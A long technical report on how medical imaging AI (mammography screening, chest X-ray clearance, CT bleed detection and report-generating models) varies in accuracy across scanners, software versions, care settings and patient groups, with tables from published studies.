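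The team tested Lunit INSIGHT MMG, MammoScreen from the French company Therapixel, and an earlier version of Vara's software, and reported the results under the labels AI-1, AI-2 and AI-3. For each system, they looked for the threshold at which it found cancer at the same rate as two radiologists reading together. They did this once on suitable data and once on data from the wrong scanner manufacturer, then compared the two thresholds on the same mammograms.

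| Change compared with a threshold from the right machine | AI-1 | AI-2 | AI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips threshold on GE: cancers detected | −30% | −13% | −33% |
| Philips threshold on GE: healthy women flagged | −78% | −39% | −70% |
| GE threshold on Philips: cancers detected | +33% | +11% | +33% |
| GE threshold on Philips: healthy women flagged | +442% | +63% | +436% |

With an increase of 442%, the software flags more than five times as many healthy women. A screening programme would notice within days because its radiologists would be overwhelmed. The first mismatch is more dangerous for autonomous reporting, because AI-3 would then issue normal reports for a third of the cancers that a properly set threshold would have flagged.

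### Opposite shifts in Switzerland and Sweden

In the Swiss study, the best threshold was lower for Philips machines than for GE machines. In the Swedish study, a threshold set on Philips images was too high for GE images. The two results therefore seem to conflict over which manufacturer's images score higher.

The disagreement might come from how Schurz and colleagues set the thresholds. They matched each one to the radiologists' detection rate. If the radiologists who read the Philips mammograms found a smaller share of the cancers, the software would need a higher threshold to match them, even if the scanner had no effect on its scores.

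Another experiment in the Swedish study avoids this problem because it used the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold or a radiologist's decision. The team calculated the AUC after deliberately mixing the manufacturers. It was too high when they compared cancers on Philips images with healthy women on GE images, and too low when they reversed the combination. For this to happen, the Swedish Philips images must have scored higher than the GE images, among the women with cancer, the healthy women or both. In Switzerland, both groups scored lower on Philips, so the shifts seem to run in opposite directions in the two countries.

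The simplest explanation is that the shift depends on the combination of software and scanner. The same Philips image processing might raise one network's scores and lower another's, depending on the images each company used for training. The Swedish results also support this, because the three systems analysed the same mammograms and AI-2 was affected much less than the other two.

The comparison between the countries wasn't controlled, however. The software was different, the Swiss mammograms were at least two and a half years newer, and the Philips and GE machines may have been different models with different settings. In Sweden, the effect of manufacturer also can't be separated from that of region, because one region used Philips and the other two used GE. The systems' AUCs differed significantly even between the two GE regions. Schurz and colleagues think a probable reason is that the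 women with and without cancer had been examined on different mixtures of equipment and software versions.

If pairing is the right explanation, nobody can write a general list of good and bad scanners for AI. All three Swedish systems had higher AUCs on Philips images than on GE images, yet Philips was the problem machine for ProFound. A hospital also can't rely on a good result for its scanner with different software, or for its software with a different scanner. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a related problem with Google's system, which needed a new threshold because of a shift in the data when it ran at 12 British sites.

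### Thresholds from the wrong women

Schurz and colleagues also set thresholds on unrepresentative groups of women and applied them to the whole Swedish screening population, aged 40 to 74.

| Women used to set the threshold | Change in cancers detected | Change in healthy women flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 40–49 only | +19% to +36% | +130% to +232% |
| Aged 50–69 only | +6% to +7% | +26% to +37% |
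| Aged 70–74 only | −2% to −9% | −11% to −26% |
| Less dense breasts only (categories A and B) | +1% to +7% | +4% to +36% |
| Denser breasts only (categories C and D) | +8% to +16% | +44% to +80% |
| Everyone except the densest category, D | +6% to +7% | +27% to +35% |

Breast density is the share of glandular and fibrous tissue, which looks white on a mammogram and can hide a tumour. It usually decreases with age. All three systems did better on older women and on less dense breasts, so matching the radiologists on younger women probably required a lower threshold, which then flagged too many older women. For autonomous reporting, it would be riskier to set the threshold on a sample of women who are too old, because it would then be too high for younger women. This can happen by accident, since Sweden invites women from the age of 40 and Britain from 50.

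The density results are puzzling because thresholds set on less dense breasts and on denser breasts both flagged too many women, even though the two groups make up the whole population. If matching the radiologists in each group required a threshold lower than the overall one, the overall threshold couldn't have matched them across both groups. Something besides density must have affected these figures, perhaps the way the researchers weighted the data. The results for the two manufacturers don't have this problem, because reversing the mismatch also reversed the direction of the error.

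The team also tested more artificial combinations. When they set thresholds on cancers in women up to 55 and healthy women over 55, detection rose by 16% to 27% and false alarms rose by 95% to 160%. With the ages reversed, detection changed by less than 4%. The type of cancer mattered less. Thresholds set only on invasive cancers raised detection by 8% to 9%, and those set only on cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue changed it by less than 5% in either direction.

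The study also measured the effect of follow-up time on the reference standard. The radiologists' readings stayed the same, but their measured sensitivity fell from 93% with one year of follow-up to 73% with two, 54% with three and 33% with four. With short follow-up, nearly all the known cancers are those the radiologists found. Longer follow-up adds cancers in patients whose exams they had read as normal, and some of these cancers may not have been visible at the time. The three AI systems did worse than the radiologists with one or two years of follow-up, and about as well with three.

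This affects the Swiss study, which followed women for only one year. Its radiologists had a sensitivity of 94.3% on the Philips machines, compared with 77.1% for the software at its separate threshold. The short follow-up probably exaggerates that difference, but is less likely to explain why the software's scores differed between machines.

### Three manufacturers with nearly the same results

The largest of these comparisons, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023), found much less variation. It tested Mia 2.0, a product meant to replace one of two readers, on 275,900 examinations from three English centres and a group of Hungarian clinics. Several of the researchers worked for Mia's developer, Kheiron Medical Technologies. The table compares the results Mia would have had alone with those of the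 radiologists who originally read the mammograms first.

| Centre and manufacturer | Mia's sensitivity | Mia's specificity | First reader's sensitivity | First reader's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nottingham, GE | 76.9% | 89.6% | 77.8% | 97.3% |
| Leeds, Hologic | 79.9% | 89.2% | 81.0% | 95.0% |
| Lincolnshire, Siemens | 77.3% | 89.9% | 76.7% | 96.4% |
| Hungary, IMS Giotto | 85.7% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 95.4% |

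Specificity does not always differ much between scanners. In England, Mia's specificity varied by less than one percentage point between scanner manufacturers. In the Swiss study, ProFound's specificity at the shared threshold ranged from 76.9% on Siemens scanners to 95.4% on Philips scanners.

Hungary's results stand out, and Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to region. They may be right, but only the Hungarian clinics used IMS Giotto machines, so the data can't separate the effect of the region from that of the machine. The Hungarian figures also count interval cancers for two years instead of three, which would raise sensitivity. If the Hungarian mammograms had simply been easier to read, the radiologists who read them first should have done better too, but their results were within the English range. That makes the machine a plausible cause, although Hungarian readers might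 work differently from English ones.

The team separately analysed examinations from 2015, for which they had more complete follow-up. Mia's sensitivity was 84.9% in Leeds, which used Hologic scanners, and 72.3% in Nottingham, which used GE. The first readers' sensitivity was also lower in Nottingham, at 67.2% compared with 82.8% in Leeds, which suggests that the difference was not due to the scanners. The Nottingham cancers were probably harder to see, or the records there included more of the cancers that everyone had missed.

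Two features of the study could hide an effect of the scanner. First, Kheiron set Mia's "pre-defined decision thresholds" using data from other patients. If it chose a separate threshold for each manufacturer, the steady English results would show that calibration works, not that one threshold suits every machine. Second, the main figures are averages over ten years, which could hide a period of poor results after a change of equipment.

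In many such comparisons, the device and the location both change. For example, when the hip-fracture model lost sensitivity between Adelaide and Stanford, the patients were different as well as the X-ray machines.

### Machines of the same model with different settings

Two scanners of the same model can process their images differently, so the manufacturer and model don't fully describe a scanner. AI companies usually design their products for the processed images, because hospitals rarely keep the raw ones. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output*, examined how much the processing and other settings vary in the United Kingdom.

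Between January 2023 and February 2024, 28 hospital physics services supplied image file headers from 498 X-ray machines of seven models. The headers, which record each machine's software version and settings, came from routine quality checks in which staff X-ray a plastic test object. Each model had at least two versions of the workstation software in use, and some had seven. Each also had between three and ten different processing versions or settings.

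Some of the variation comes from preference. Of 116 GE Pristina machines, 74 used one contrast setting and 40 used another. Five screening units had Fujifilm machines, seven in total, and each unit used its own processing settings. One unit had a Siemens machine with custom processing named after the unit.

The radiation dose also varied. Hospitals can ask Siemens to raise or lower its machines' dose, and only about a third of the 75 Siemens machines used the standard level. The rest ranged from 80% to 150% of it. X-ray images are grainy because the detector records a limited number of photons, and this noise, relative to the signal, is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. If nothing else changes, 150% of the standard dose gives an image with about 18% less relative noise (1 − 1/√1.5). A longer exposure can also blur the image if the woman moves.

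Most mammography machines have an *anti-scatter grid* in front of the detector, which absorbs X-rays that have scattered inside the breast and would otherwise fog the image. Hologic has used two grid designs. Of its older Selenia Dimensions machines, 78% had a honeycomb-like grid, whereas all the newer 3Dimensions machines had a linear one. The Siemens machines with a dose below the standard level used no grid for thinner breasts and corrected for the scattered rays in software. The plates that compress the breast can be flat, curved or flexible. Each type produces a different pattern of thickness across the breast, which the processing then compensates for.

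The audit recorded settings and did not measure AI performance, so it shows how many different kinds of image an AI system may receive in one country, but not how many of them would change its error rate. Mackenzie and colleagues expect that some differences between software versions don't affect the image at all, and the test object only roughly resembles a breast.

*Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) tests 11 research models from a public competition, separately and combined, on 28,278 mammograms, 324 of them from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. Differences in acquisition settings were associated with differences of up to 10 percentage points in sensitivity and 5 in specificity. When exposure was one standard deviation higher, the combined model's specificity was 4.5 points lower, but radiologists' specificity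 showed no clear change. With stronger compression, radiologists' specificity was slightly lower, but the software's was not.

These are associations in routine data. Machines usually give thicker and denser breasts more radiation, so the breasts themselves may account for part of the effect even after statistical adjustment. But if a setting can affect the software without changing the radiologists' results, quality control can't rely on radiologists' satisfaction with the images to show that the AI is working properly.

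### When the scanner's software changes

A hospital's images can also change without a new machine. Mackenzie and colleagues describe an earlier retrospective study in which an AI system recommended further tests for several times as many women after the mammography machines' image processing was upgraded. The upgrade had changed the sharpness of the images, but people could hardly see the difference. Setting a new threshold brought the rate back to normal.

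That upgrade made the software flag more women, which any department would notice. An upgrade that lowered the scores would be much harder to notice in an autonomous service. Judging by the Swiss figures, if a clinic using ProFound at a threshold of 23 replaced its Siemens machine with a Philips one, the share of examinations cleared would rise from about 77% to 95%, and the share of cancers missed from about one in ten to one in three.

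It's hard to predict from a manufacturer's description whether an upgrade will have this effect. Hologic's upgrades have included a higher dose for smaller breasts, a less prominent white line along the skin, better handling of metal objects and changes to the brightness of implants. Most manufacturers issue notes on what has changed, but Mackenzie and colleagues say these are not always complete. Hospitals sometimes can't reverse an upgrade that harms the AI's performance.

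Upgrades also don't reach all machines at the same time. Mackenzie's team followed 26 Hologic machines from 2011 to 2024 and found between two and six software versions in use at any one time. One version lasted ten years, while others disappeared after a year or two. If a company trains its product on images with several years of follow-up, some of those images may therefore come from versions that few hospitals still use.

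The Swedish study suggests that such changes can add up. Schurz and colleagues set thresholds using healthy women examined in 2008–2012 and women with cancer examined in 2015–2019. On representative data, these thresholds raised cancer detection by 17% to 19% and the number of healthy women flagged by 87% to 130%. They think the main causes were differences in machine models and software versions between the two periods. When the cancers came from the early period and the healthy women from the late one, detection changed much less, ranging from a 3% fall to a 1% rise.

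The AI software changes too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that commercial mammography products receive regular updates, but it cites only one earlier study that compared two successive versions. In that study, the newer version was more sensitive than the radiologists. An update that improves average performance could still worsen the scores on one scanner, since retrained networks can differ most on images least like their training data.

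A threshold is therefore only known to be right for one version of the AI on one kind of image. The British audit found 36 combinations of machine model and processing, without counting differences in dose, grids or compression plates. Testing each AI update on all of them would require more cancer cases than most programmes have. As a more modest safeguard, the software could read the version number in each file's header and send any examination with an untested version to a radiologist. That would catch most upgrades on the first day but miss changes to settings that don't alter the version number.

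## The same system in different patients and care settings

Two hospitals with the same scanner, software and threshold can still miss disease at different rates, because one may mostly X-ray frail inpatients while the other mostly X-rays people who walk in with a cough. The best evidence on this from an autonomous product comes from tests of ChestLink, which researchers ran on old X-rays from Finnish health centres, Danish hospitals and Birmingham without affecting anyone's care.

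### ChestLink in health centres and hospitals

*Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022) covers X-rays of primary care patients in the city of Oulu from 2019 and 2020. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) covers X-rays from January 2020 of emergency, ward and outpatient clinic patients at four hospitals in the Danish capital region.

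| | Oulu health centres | Danish hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays analysed | 9,579 | 1,529 |
| Normal according to the reference standard | 48.5% | 28.1% |
| Cleared by ChestLink | 1,701 (17.8%) | 130 (8.5%) |
| Specificity | 36.4% | 28.0% |
| Abnormal X-rays cleared | 9 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 99.8% | 99.1% |

ChestLink correctly cleared 17.7% of X-rays in Oulu and 7.8% in Denmark, mostly because a larger share of the Oulu X-rays were normal. If it had had the same specificity in Denmark as in Finland, it would have correctly cleared about 10% of the Danish X-rays, so the different share of normal X-rays accounts for about three-quarters of the gap. Among the Danish outpatients, it correctly cleared 11.6%, according to RSNA.

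The rest of the gap comes from the lower specificity in Denmark, where it was 28% compared with 36% in Oulu, a difference too large to be due to chance. The definition of "normal" can't easily explain it, because the Danish radiologists used the word only for X-rays with no abnormality at all, which should be the easiest to clear. The Danish patients' median age was 69, and hospital patients probably have more old scars and worn joints that raise the scores. The Danish version of the software also processed both front and side views, whereas the Oulu version used only the front view, and a second image adds another chance of a suspicious finding.

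The share of healthy patients doesn't always predict the clearance rate. In Birmingham, about 45% of the X-rays were normal, nearly as many as in Oulu, but ChestLink cleared only 10.5%. In tests on about a million X-rays, ChestLink cleared between 10% and 55% of the normal ones, depending on the dataset, according to Keski-Filppula's paper. A hospital can't estimate its own saving from such a wide range.

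### Nine misses or 156

The sensitivities in the table look like a small advantage for the health centres, but the two teams counted misses differently.

In Oulu, a program supplied by Oxipit sorted the original radiology reports into normal and abnormal. After the researchers removed the reports it had sorted wrongly, 156 X-rays remained that ChestLink had cleared but a radiologist had reported as abnormal. Two radiologists reviewed these and dismissed the findings in 147 as insignificant or overdiagnosed, including healed rib fractures and small strips of collapsed lung. Of the other nine, four showed a slightly enlarged heart, four showed a faint opacity and one showed a small collection of fluid. If the original reports had stood, ChestLink would have missed about 3% of the abnormal X-rays instead of 0.2%.

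Most of the 147 decisions were probably right, but the two reviewers co-authored the study with an Oxipit employee and presumably knew that ChestLink had cleared every X-ray they reviewed. They also classed any finding visible only from the side as insignificant, because this version of ChestLink didn't analyse side views. That is a fair way to judge the network, but a patient whose disease shows only from the side would still receive a normal report.

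The review was also one-sided, because the radiologists removed trivial findings from the misses but not from the 4,926 abnormal X-rays that ChestLink had flagged, which must have included healed ribs too. If half of those flagged X-rays were equally trivial, the sensitivity would hardly change (99.6%), but the specificity would fall from 36% to about 24%, below the Danish figure. The apparent advantage of primary care could therefore come partly from the one-sided review.

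The Danish radiologists, by contrast, counted trivial abnormalities such as slight wear in the spine or an extra rib, and these made up nine of the ten Danish misses. Under the Finnish rule, those nine would count as normal and the Danish sensitivity would be 99.9%. These results are not good evidence that ChestLink misses significant disease more often in hospitals than in health centres, but the one remaining Danish miss is too few to show that the rates are equal.

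### The price of a higher clearance rate

ChestLink's threshold was fixed in both studies. In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), Plesner's team studied the effect of other thresholds by adapting Annalise Enterprise CXR, an assistive product, for a use outside its licence. The vendor rescaled the tool's 85 scores for abnormal findings and used the highest as each X-ray's overall score. The 1,961 patients came from four Danish hospitals in the first 12 days of January 2020, so many may also have been in the earlier study.

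Two chest radiologists called an X-ray "remarkable" if it showed anything beyond a list of harmless findings. By this looser standard, 730 X-rays (37%) were unremarkable and 1,231 were remarkable. The table's miss counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Remarkable X-rays cleared | Clearance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% | 179 | about 1 | 9% |
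| 99.0% | 47.1% | 344 | about 12 | 18% |
| 98.0% | 52.7% | 385 | about 25 | 21% |

Moving from the first row to the second nearly doubles the number of unremarkable X-rays cleared, with one extra miss for every 15 additional X-rays cleared. The trade-off is much worse from the second row to the third, with one extra miss for every three or four. It would also differ between hospitals, because the scores depend on how subtle their patients' disease is.

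The top row depends on about one X-ray, presumably that of a 49-year-old woman with a faint fresh rib fracture that, according to RSNA, the AI missed at every threshold. The original radiologist had missed it too. The researchers found these thresholds using the same patients on whom they measured performance, so a hospital that adopted the 99.9% threshold might well get a lower sensitivity.

### Worse misses than a radiologist's

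In the first Danish study, radiologists identified 72.3% of abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of those with critical findings in their original reports, while ChestLink flagged 99.1% and 99.8%. But ChestLink achieved this by also flagging 309 of the 429 normal X-rays. A radiologist who did that would send most healthy patients for further checks.

The second study made a fairer comparison by adjusting the tool's threshold until the tool missed as many remarkable X-rays as the original reports did, 158 of 1,231. A chest radiologist then graded each miss without knowing whether it came from the tool or the report. A miss was "critical" if the finding would make the radiologist phone the referring doctor, check that somebody had acted on it, or call for follow-up imaging. It was "clinically significant" if the radiologist would expect some action.

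| Severity of the missed finding | Software | Original reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |
| All misses | 158 | 158 |

The software made about twice as many critical misses as the radiologists, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.01). The differences in the other two rows could easily be due to chance. The software matched the radiologists on critical misses only when its sensitivity was raised to 95.4%. At that setting it missed about 57 remarkable X-rays in all, about a third as many as the radiologists missed.

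Plesner suggests that radiologists interpret a scan using the patient's symptoms, which the software doesn't have. A 67-year-old woman in the study had a tumour that resembled a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist reported it and she was referred for CT, but the software cleared the X-ray at the 98.0% threshold. Another possible reason is that radiologists deliberately leave trivial findings out of their reports, which the study would count as insignificant misses. Either way, software that only matches radiologists' average sensitivity would make care worse.

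Radiologists' measured miss rate also depends heavily on how researchers look for misses. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) searched 25,104 signed reports from a general hospital and a cancer centre in the Netherlands, using another Oxipit product that compares each X-ray with its report. The product flagged 5,289 disagreements, and a radiologist employed by Oxipit dismissed nearly all of them, spending about three seconds on each. The hospitals confirmed 35 relevant misses: 25 nodules or masses, six small collapsed lungs and four patches of dense lung. The rate was 0.11% of X-rays at the general hospital and 0.26% at the cancer centre, where more of the patients had abnormalities that could be missed.

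Together, these misses were 0.14% of the Dutch X-rays, whereas Danish radiologists missed a critical or clinically significant finding in 58 of 1,961 (3%). Much of this roughly 20-fold difference probably comes from how misses were counted. The Dutch figure includes only abnormalities that the software detected and a hurried reviewer accepted, while the Danish experts re-read every image. A vendor comparing its product with "radiologists' error rate" could use either figure.

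Software and radiologists can miss bleeds at similar rates but in different patients. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* reports on a test of Aidoc's triage software on 4,946 emergency head CT scans from 18 hospitals. Of the 267 confirmed bleeds, the software missed 33 and the radiologists' original reports missed 29. None of the confirmed bleeds was missed by both, but such a bleed would have gone unnoticed because only disagreements got a second look. About 85% of the radiologists' misses happened outside normal working hours, while many of the software's misses lay just beneath the skull. The product is meant to be used alongside a radiologist, and together they found all 267 bleeds. Using the software alone would have replaced the radiologists' 29 misses with 33 different ones.

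### Patients who can't stand up

Radiographers take most chest X-rays with the patient standing and facing the detector, so the beam enters from behind. If a patient is too ill to stand, they take the X-ray in bed with a mobile machine, and the beam usually enters from the front. Studies of autonomous clearance tend to leave out these patients, who are among the sickest in the hospital.

In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) tested Lunit INSIGHT CXR3 on X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. Of 2,080 first examinations, they excluded 297 bedside X-rays, 102 of children and 11 that didn't show the whole chest. At a cautious threshold, the software cleared 18.8% of the remaining 1,670, or 15.1% of all 2,080. The researchers sensibly report the lower figure as the workload saving.

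CXR3 is an assistive product that scores ten kinds of abnormality and was not designed to recognise normal X-rays. The researchers treated an X-ray as normal if its highest score was below a threshold. They tried the vendor's default threshold and the cautious one, which they set using the same X-rays so that the software would flag 95% of the abnormal ones. Three chest radiologists decided what each X-ray showed.

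| What the cleared X-rays showed | Cautious threshold | Vendor's default |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing abnormal | 254 | 442 |
| Clinically irrelevant findings | 45 | 202 |
| Clinically relevant findings | 11 | 81 |
| Urgent findings | 4 | 28 |
| Critical findings | 0 | 0 |
| All cleared | 314 | 753 |

At the default threshold, about one in seven cleared X-rays showed something relevant or urgent, compared with one in 21 at the cautious threshold. A department would therefore make a serious mistake if it used its assistive software's factory setting for autonomous clearance, although that setting may work well for its original purpose.

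Of the four urgent misses at the cautious threshold, one was a mass at the root of the lung, confirmed by CT. CXR3 may have missed it because the system checks for widening of the central chest only higher up. Another was a nodule that earlier CT scans had shown to be a harmless lymph node. Schalekamp and colleagues compare their results with the Finnish and Danish ones and suggest that AI systems seem robust to differences in population. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the studies used different products, thresholds and definitions of a miss.

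Excluding bedside X-rays does little to distort the estimates for ChestLink, because it issues normal reports only for adults X-rayed upright from behind. The risk is instead that it misidentifies which X-rays qualify. In Topff's study, Oxipit's software used information stored with the images and rejected 356 of 25,460 because of the patient's age or the direction of the beam. If a radiographer records the wrong direction, such a check could let a bedside X-ray through. The Finnish researchers also left out rotated and poor-quality images, which a live service would have to detect.

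### Bleeds and fractures on CT

Researchers have published more about the patients in whom CT software fails, though this software assists radiologists or reorders their work and doesn't issue final reports. Voter, Meram and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic accuracy and failure mode analysis of a deep learning algorithm*, ran Aidoc's haemorrhage software on head scans of 3,605 emergency patients in Wisconsin. It missed 27 of 349 bleeds, while the neuroradiologists who first read the scans missed six.

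Ridley reports in *How well can AI software spot intracranial bleeding on head CT?* that the software's accuracy varied with the patient's age, previous brain surgery, and the type and number of bleeds, even after the researchers adjusted for the other factors. They found no systematic difference in measurable image properties, such as texture, between the scans the software got right and those it got wrong. They could not explain why the software's sensitivity was lower than in earlier studies.

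Results for the same company's software elsewhere suggest that the patients affect its performance. The third row below comes from a prospective study by Savage and colleagues, which *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* summarises. The last row comes from *Assessment of commercially available artificial intelligence software for differentiating hemorrhage from contrast*.

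| Patients | Share of bleeds flagged |
|---|---|
| Emergency patients in Wisconsin | 92.3% |
| Emergency patients from 18 hospitals | 87.6% |
| Patients at a single centre | 87.8% |
| Stroke patients after treatment, with contrast dye possibly left in the brain | 65.2% |

Chance could explain much of the variation in the first three rows, but the last row differs markedly from them. Contrast dye, like fresh blood, looks bright on CT, and the software mistook about a third of the bleeds for dye. A hospital could exclude these patients from autonomous reporting if the software had access to records showing that they had just had treatment.

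In a larger test, commercial software missed small and old bleeds more often than large and fresh ones. *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, 2025) examined a year of head scans at Emory University, 48,208 scans with 3,136 bleeds. The software, which the paper doesn't name, flagged 81.5% of the bleeds, compared with 93.6% in the evidence for its FDA clearance. It flagged 95.9% of bleeds larger than 10 mm but 75.2% of small ones, and 86.8% of fresh bleeds but 66.8% of old ones.

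These figures imply that about 70% of Emory's bleeds were small. At a hospital where only 30% were small, the same commercial software would flag about 90% of bleeds, close to the FDA figure. The difference would be due to the spectrum effect, since the software would handle any given scan the same way.

Measurement error may explain some of the missing sensitivity. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to decide from each written report whether the patient had a bleed, and in a check on 100 reports its specificity was 97%. If it wrongly recorded a bleed for 1% of the 45,000 patients without one, it would have added about 450 false bleeds. The software would have correctly left almost all of these scans unflagged, but they would count as misses and make up three-quarters of the 580 recorded. The gap in sensitivity between small and large bleeds might also be smaller than it appears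 if vague reports tend to concern small bleeds.

In other studies too, most missed bleeds were small. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, which covers a British company that reads scans remotely, found that the software missed 16 bleeds, none of which the auditing radiologists thought significant. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, 10 of the 11 missed bleeds had the lowest severity grade. This is somewhat reassuring, but small bleeds can grow, and a normal report might lead a doctor to restart a patient's blood thinners.

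It is harder to say which type of bleed software is most likely to miss. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, which pools earlier studies, finds that research models have the lowest sensitivity for epidural bleeds, between the skull and the brain's outer membrane. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* finds the lowest sensitivity for subdural bleeds, just beneath that membrane. The estimates for epidural bleeds are so imprecise that the two findings don't really conflict, but neither ranking is reliable enough to use in a risk analysis.

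Aidoc's software for detecting neck fractures did worse, flagging only 67 of 122 fractures in Wisconsin, according to Voter, Larson and colleagues' *Diagnostic Accuracy and Failure Mode Analysis of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2021). Old fractures and fractures of bony spurs were especially common among the fractures it missed, according to Ridley's *Does radiology AI need more clinical validation?*, while scanner model made no significant difference. The 2021 paper seems to contradict itself about age. Its abstract reports that patient characteristics made no difference, but a passage Ridley quotes lists age among the things that affected sensitivity.

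*Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application*, a more recent test of a fracture application, reports a sensitivity of 90.3% on scans from the United States and France. The software may be better, but the test also counted only fresh fractures, which leaves out the old ones that Aidoc's product often missed in Wisconsin.

### Age, sex and ethnicity

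Performance gaps between groups of patients can arise from these differences in disease and from the network itself. The best-known evidence comes from *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations* (2021). Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained research networks on large public collections of American chest X-rays and counted how often the networks labelled patients with a recorded disease "no finding", the error that matters most in autonomous reporting. This error was generally more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for those with low incomes.

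In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) disputed the interpretation. They pointed out that the groups differed in more than the characteristic under study, and that the disease labels came from a program that read reports and made mistakes.

Such mistakes can make miss rates appear to differ between groups when they don't. Suppose software misses 5% of abnormal X-rays and clears half of normal ones in two groups of 1,000 patients, with 500 abnormal X-rays in one group and 100 in the other. The labelling program wrongly marks 2% of normal X-rays as abnormal. In the sicker group, this adds 5 false misses to 25 real ones, so the measured miss rate is 5.9% (30 of 510 X-rays labelled abnormal). In the healthier group, it adds 9 false misses to 5 real ones, so the measured rate is 11.9%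 (14 of 118), about twice as high even though the software performs equally well in both groups.

This might account for part of the gap for patients under 20, who are usually healthier, but it doesn't show that the other gaps aren't real. Errors in reports can also hide a real gap, for example if radiologists overlook a disease more often in women and the network learns to do the same. To find out which gaps are real, researchers need experts to re-read enough X-rays from each group, or follow-up that shows what the patients actually had.

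Networks can infer a patient's race from scans. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC on chest X-rays was between 0.91 and 0.99, and the networks still did well on images so degraded that people could make out little in them. Body size and the mix of diseases explained only a small part of this accuracy. As with recognising the hospital, being able to predict race from an image doesn't prove that a disease score depends on race.

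*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that research networks whose embeddings contained more demographic information tended to have larger performance gaps between demographic groups. Training methods designed to remove these gaps could do so on data like the training data, but the gaps often returned when the corrected networks were tested on X-rays from other hospitals. A vendor's evidence that its product is fair at the development sites is therefore weak evidence that it will be fair at a new site.

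Recent tests of commercial products are too small to settle whether performance differs between groups of patients. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) evaluates two models for finding blood clots in the lungs. Both did worse on small clots. Their performance was broadly similar across groups of patients, but the study included too few patients from ethnic minorities for a firm conclusion. Chavoshi's team at Emory found that performance at detecting bleeds did vary with patient demographics.

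Better autonomous products miss less, which makes such gaps harder to measure. The ten Danish misses are too few to compare the 776 women with the 753 men. The Oulu researchers had no access to patients' demographic details, so they couldn't compare ChestLink's nine misses by age, sex or ethnicity.

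## Errors of systems that write whole reports

ChestLink and the other products discussed so far score a scan and compare the scores with thresholds. Newer software writes the whole report, for abnormal scans as well as normal ones. Some radiologists would let it report chest X-rays without a radiologist. For now a radiologist has to approve each report, so the studies below measure the quality of drafts, not autonomous reports.

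### From picture to sentences

Systems that write whole reports are vision-language models. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Northwestern Medicine, an American group of 12 hospitals, built for its own radiologists. The model places the new X-ray on the right half of a square picture and an earlier one on the left. A network called the image encoder cuts the picture into tiles of 16 by 16 pixels and converts them into lists of numbers. A second network, the text decoder, receives these numbers with a prompt that gives the radiologist's name, the type of X-ray, the reason for the examination, and the type and age of the earlier scan. It then writes the report roughly one word at a time.

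If w₁, w₂ and so on are the words, the probability of a report is

p(report | image, prompt) = p(w₁ | image, prompt) × p(w₂ | w₁, image, prompt) × …

Each factor is the probability of the next word given the image, the prompt and all the words so far. Training raises the probability of the words that radiologists wrote about the training images. But radiologists also report things that the image doesn't show. They write "unchanged since March" because they have the March X-ray open too, and they note that they telephoned the ward. A model can learn that such phrases are common in reports without learning when they are true.

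Northwestern's developers put "None" in the prompt when the archive had no earlier X-ray, so that the model could learn when not to write a comparison (Huang 2025, supplement). But the prompt can also cause errors, because a request that mentions pneumonia makes the model more likely to write "pneumonia" whatever the X-ray shows.

### Errors that a classifier can't make

A classifier can miss a finding or raise a false alarm. A generated report can also name the right finding but get a detail wrong. In the table, the omission and the two invented statements come from *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The other two examples and all the consequences are hypothetical.

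| Error | Example | What could follow if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The model Lingshu left out a large collapsed lung in a 26-year-old man | The patient goes untreated |
| Invented finding | The model MedVersa reported a collapsed lung in a man who had fluid around his lung and heart | An unnecessary procedure |
| Wrong side | Fluid on the left becomes fluid on the right | A drain in the wrong side of the chest |
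| Wrong severity | A large collapse becomes a small one | Treatment comes too late |
| Invented comparison | Lingshu compared an X-ray with an earlier one it had never received | A doctor takes a new nodule for an old one |

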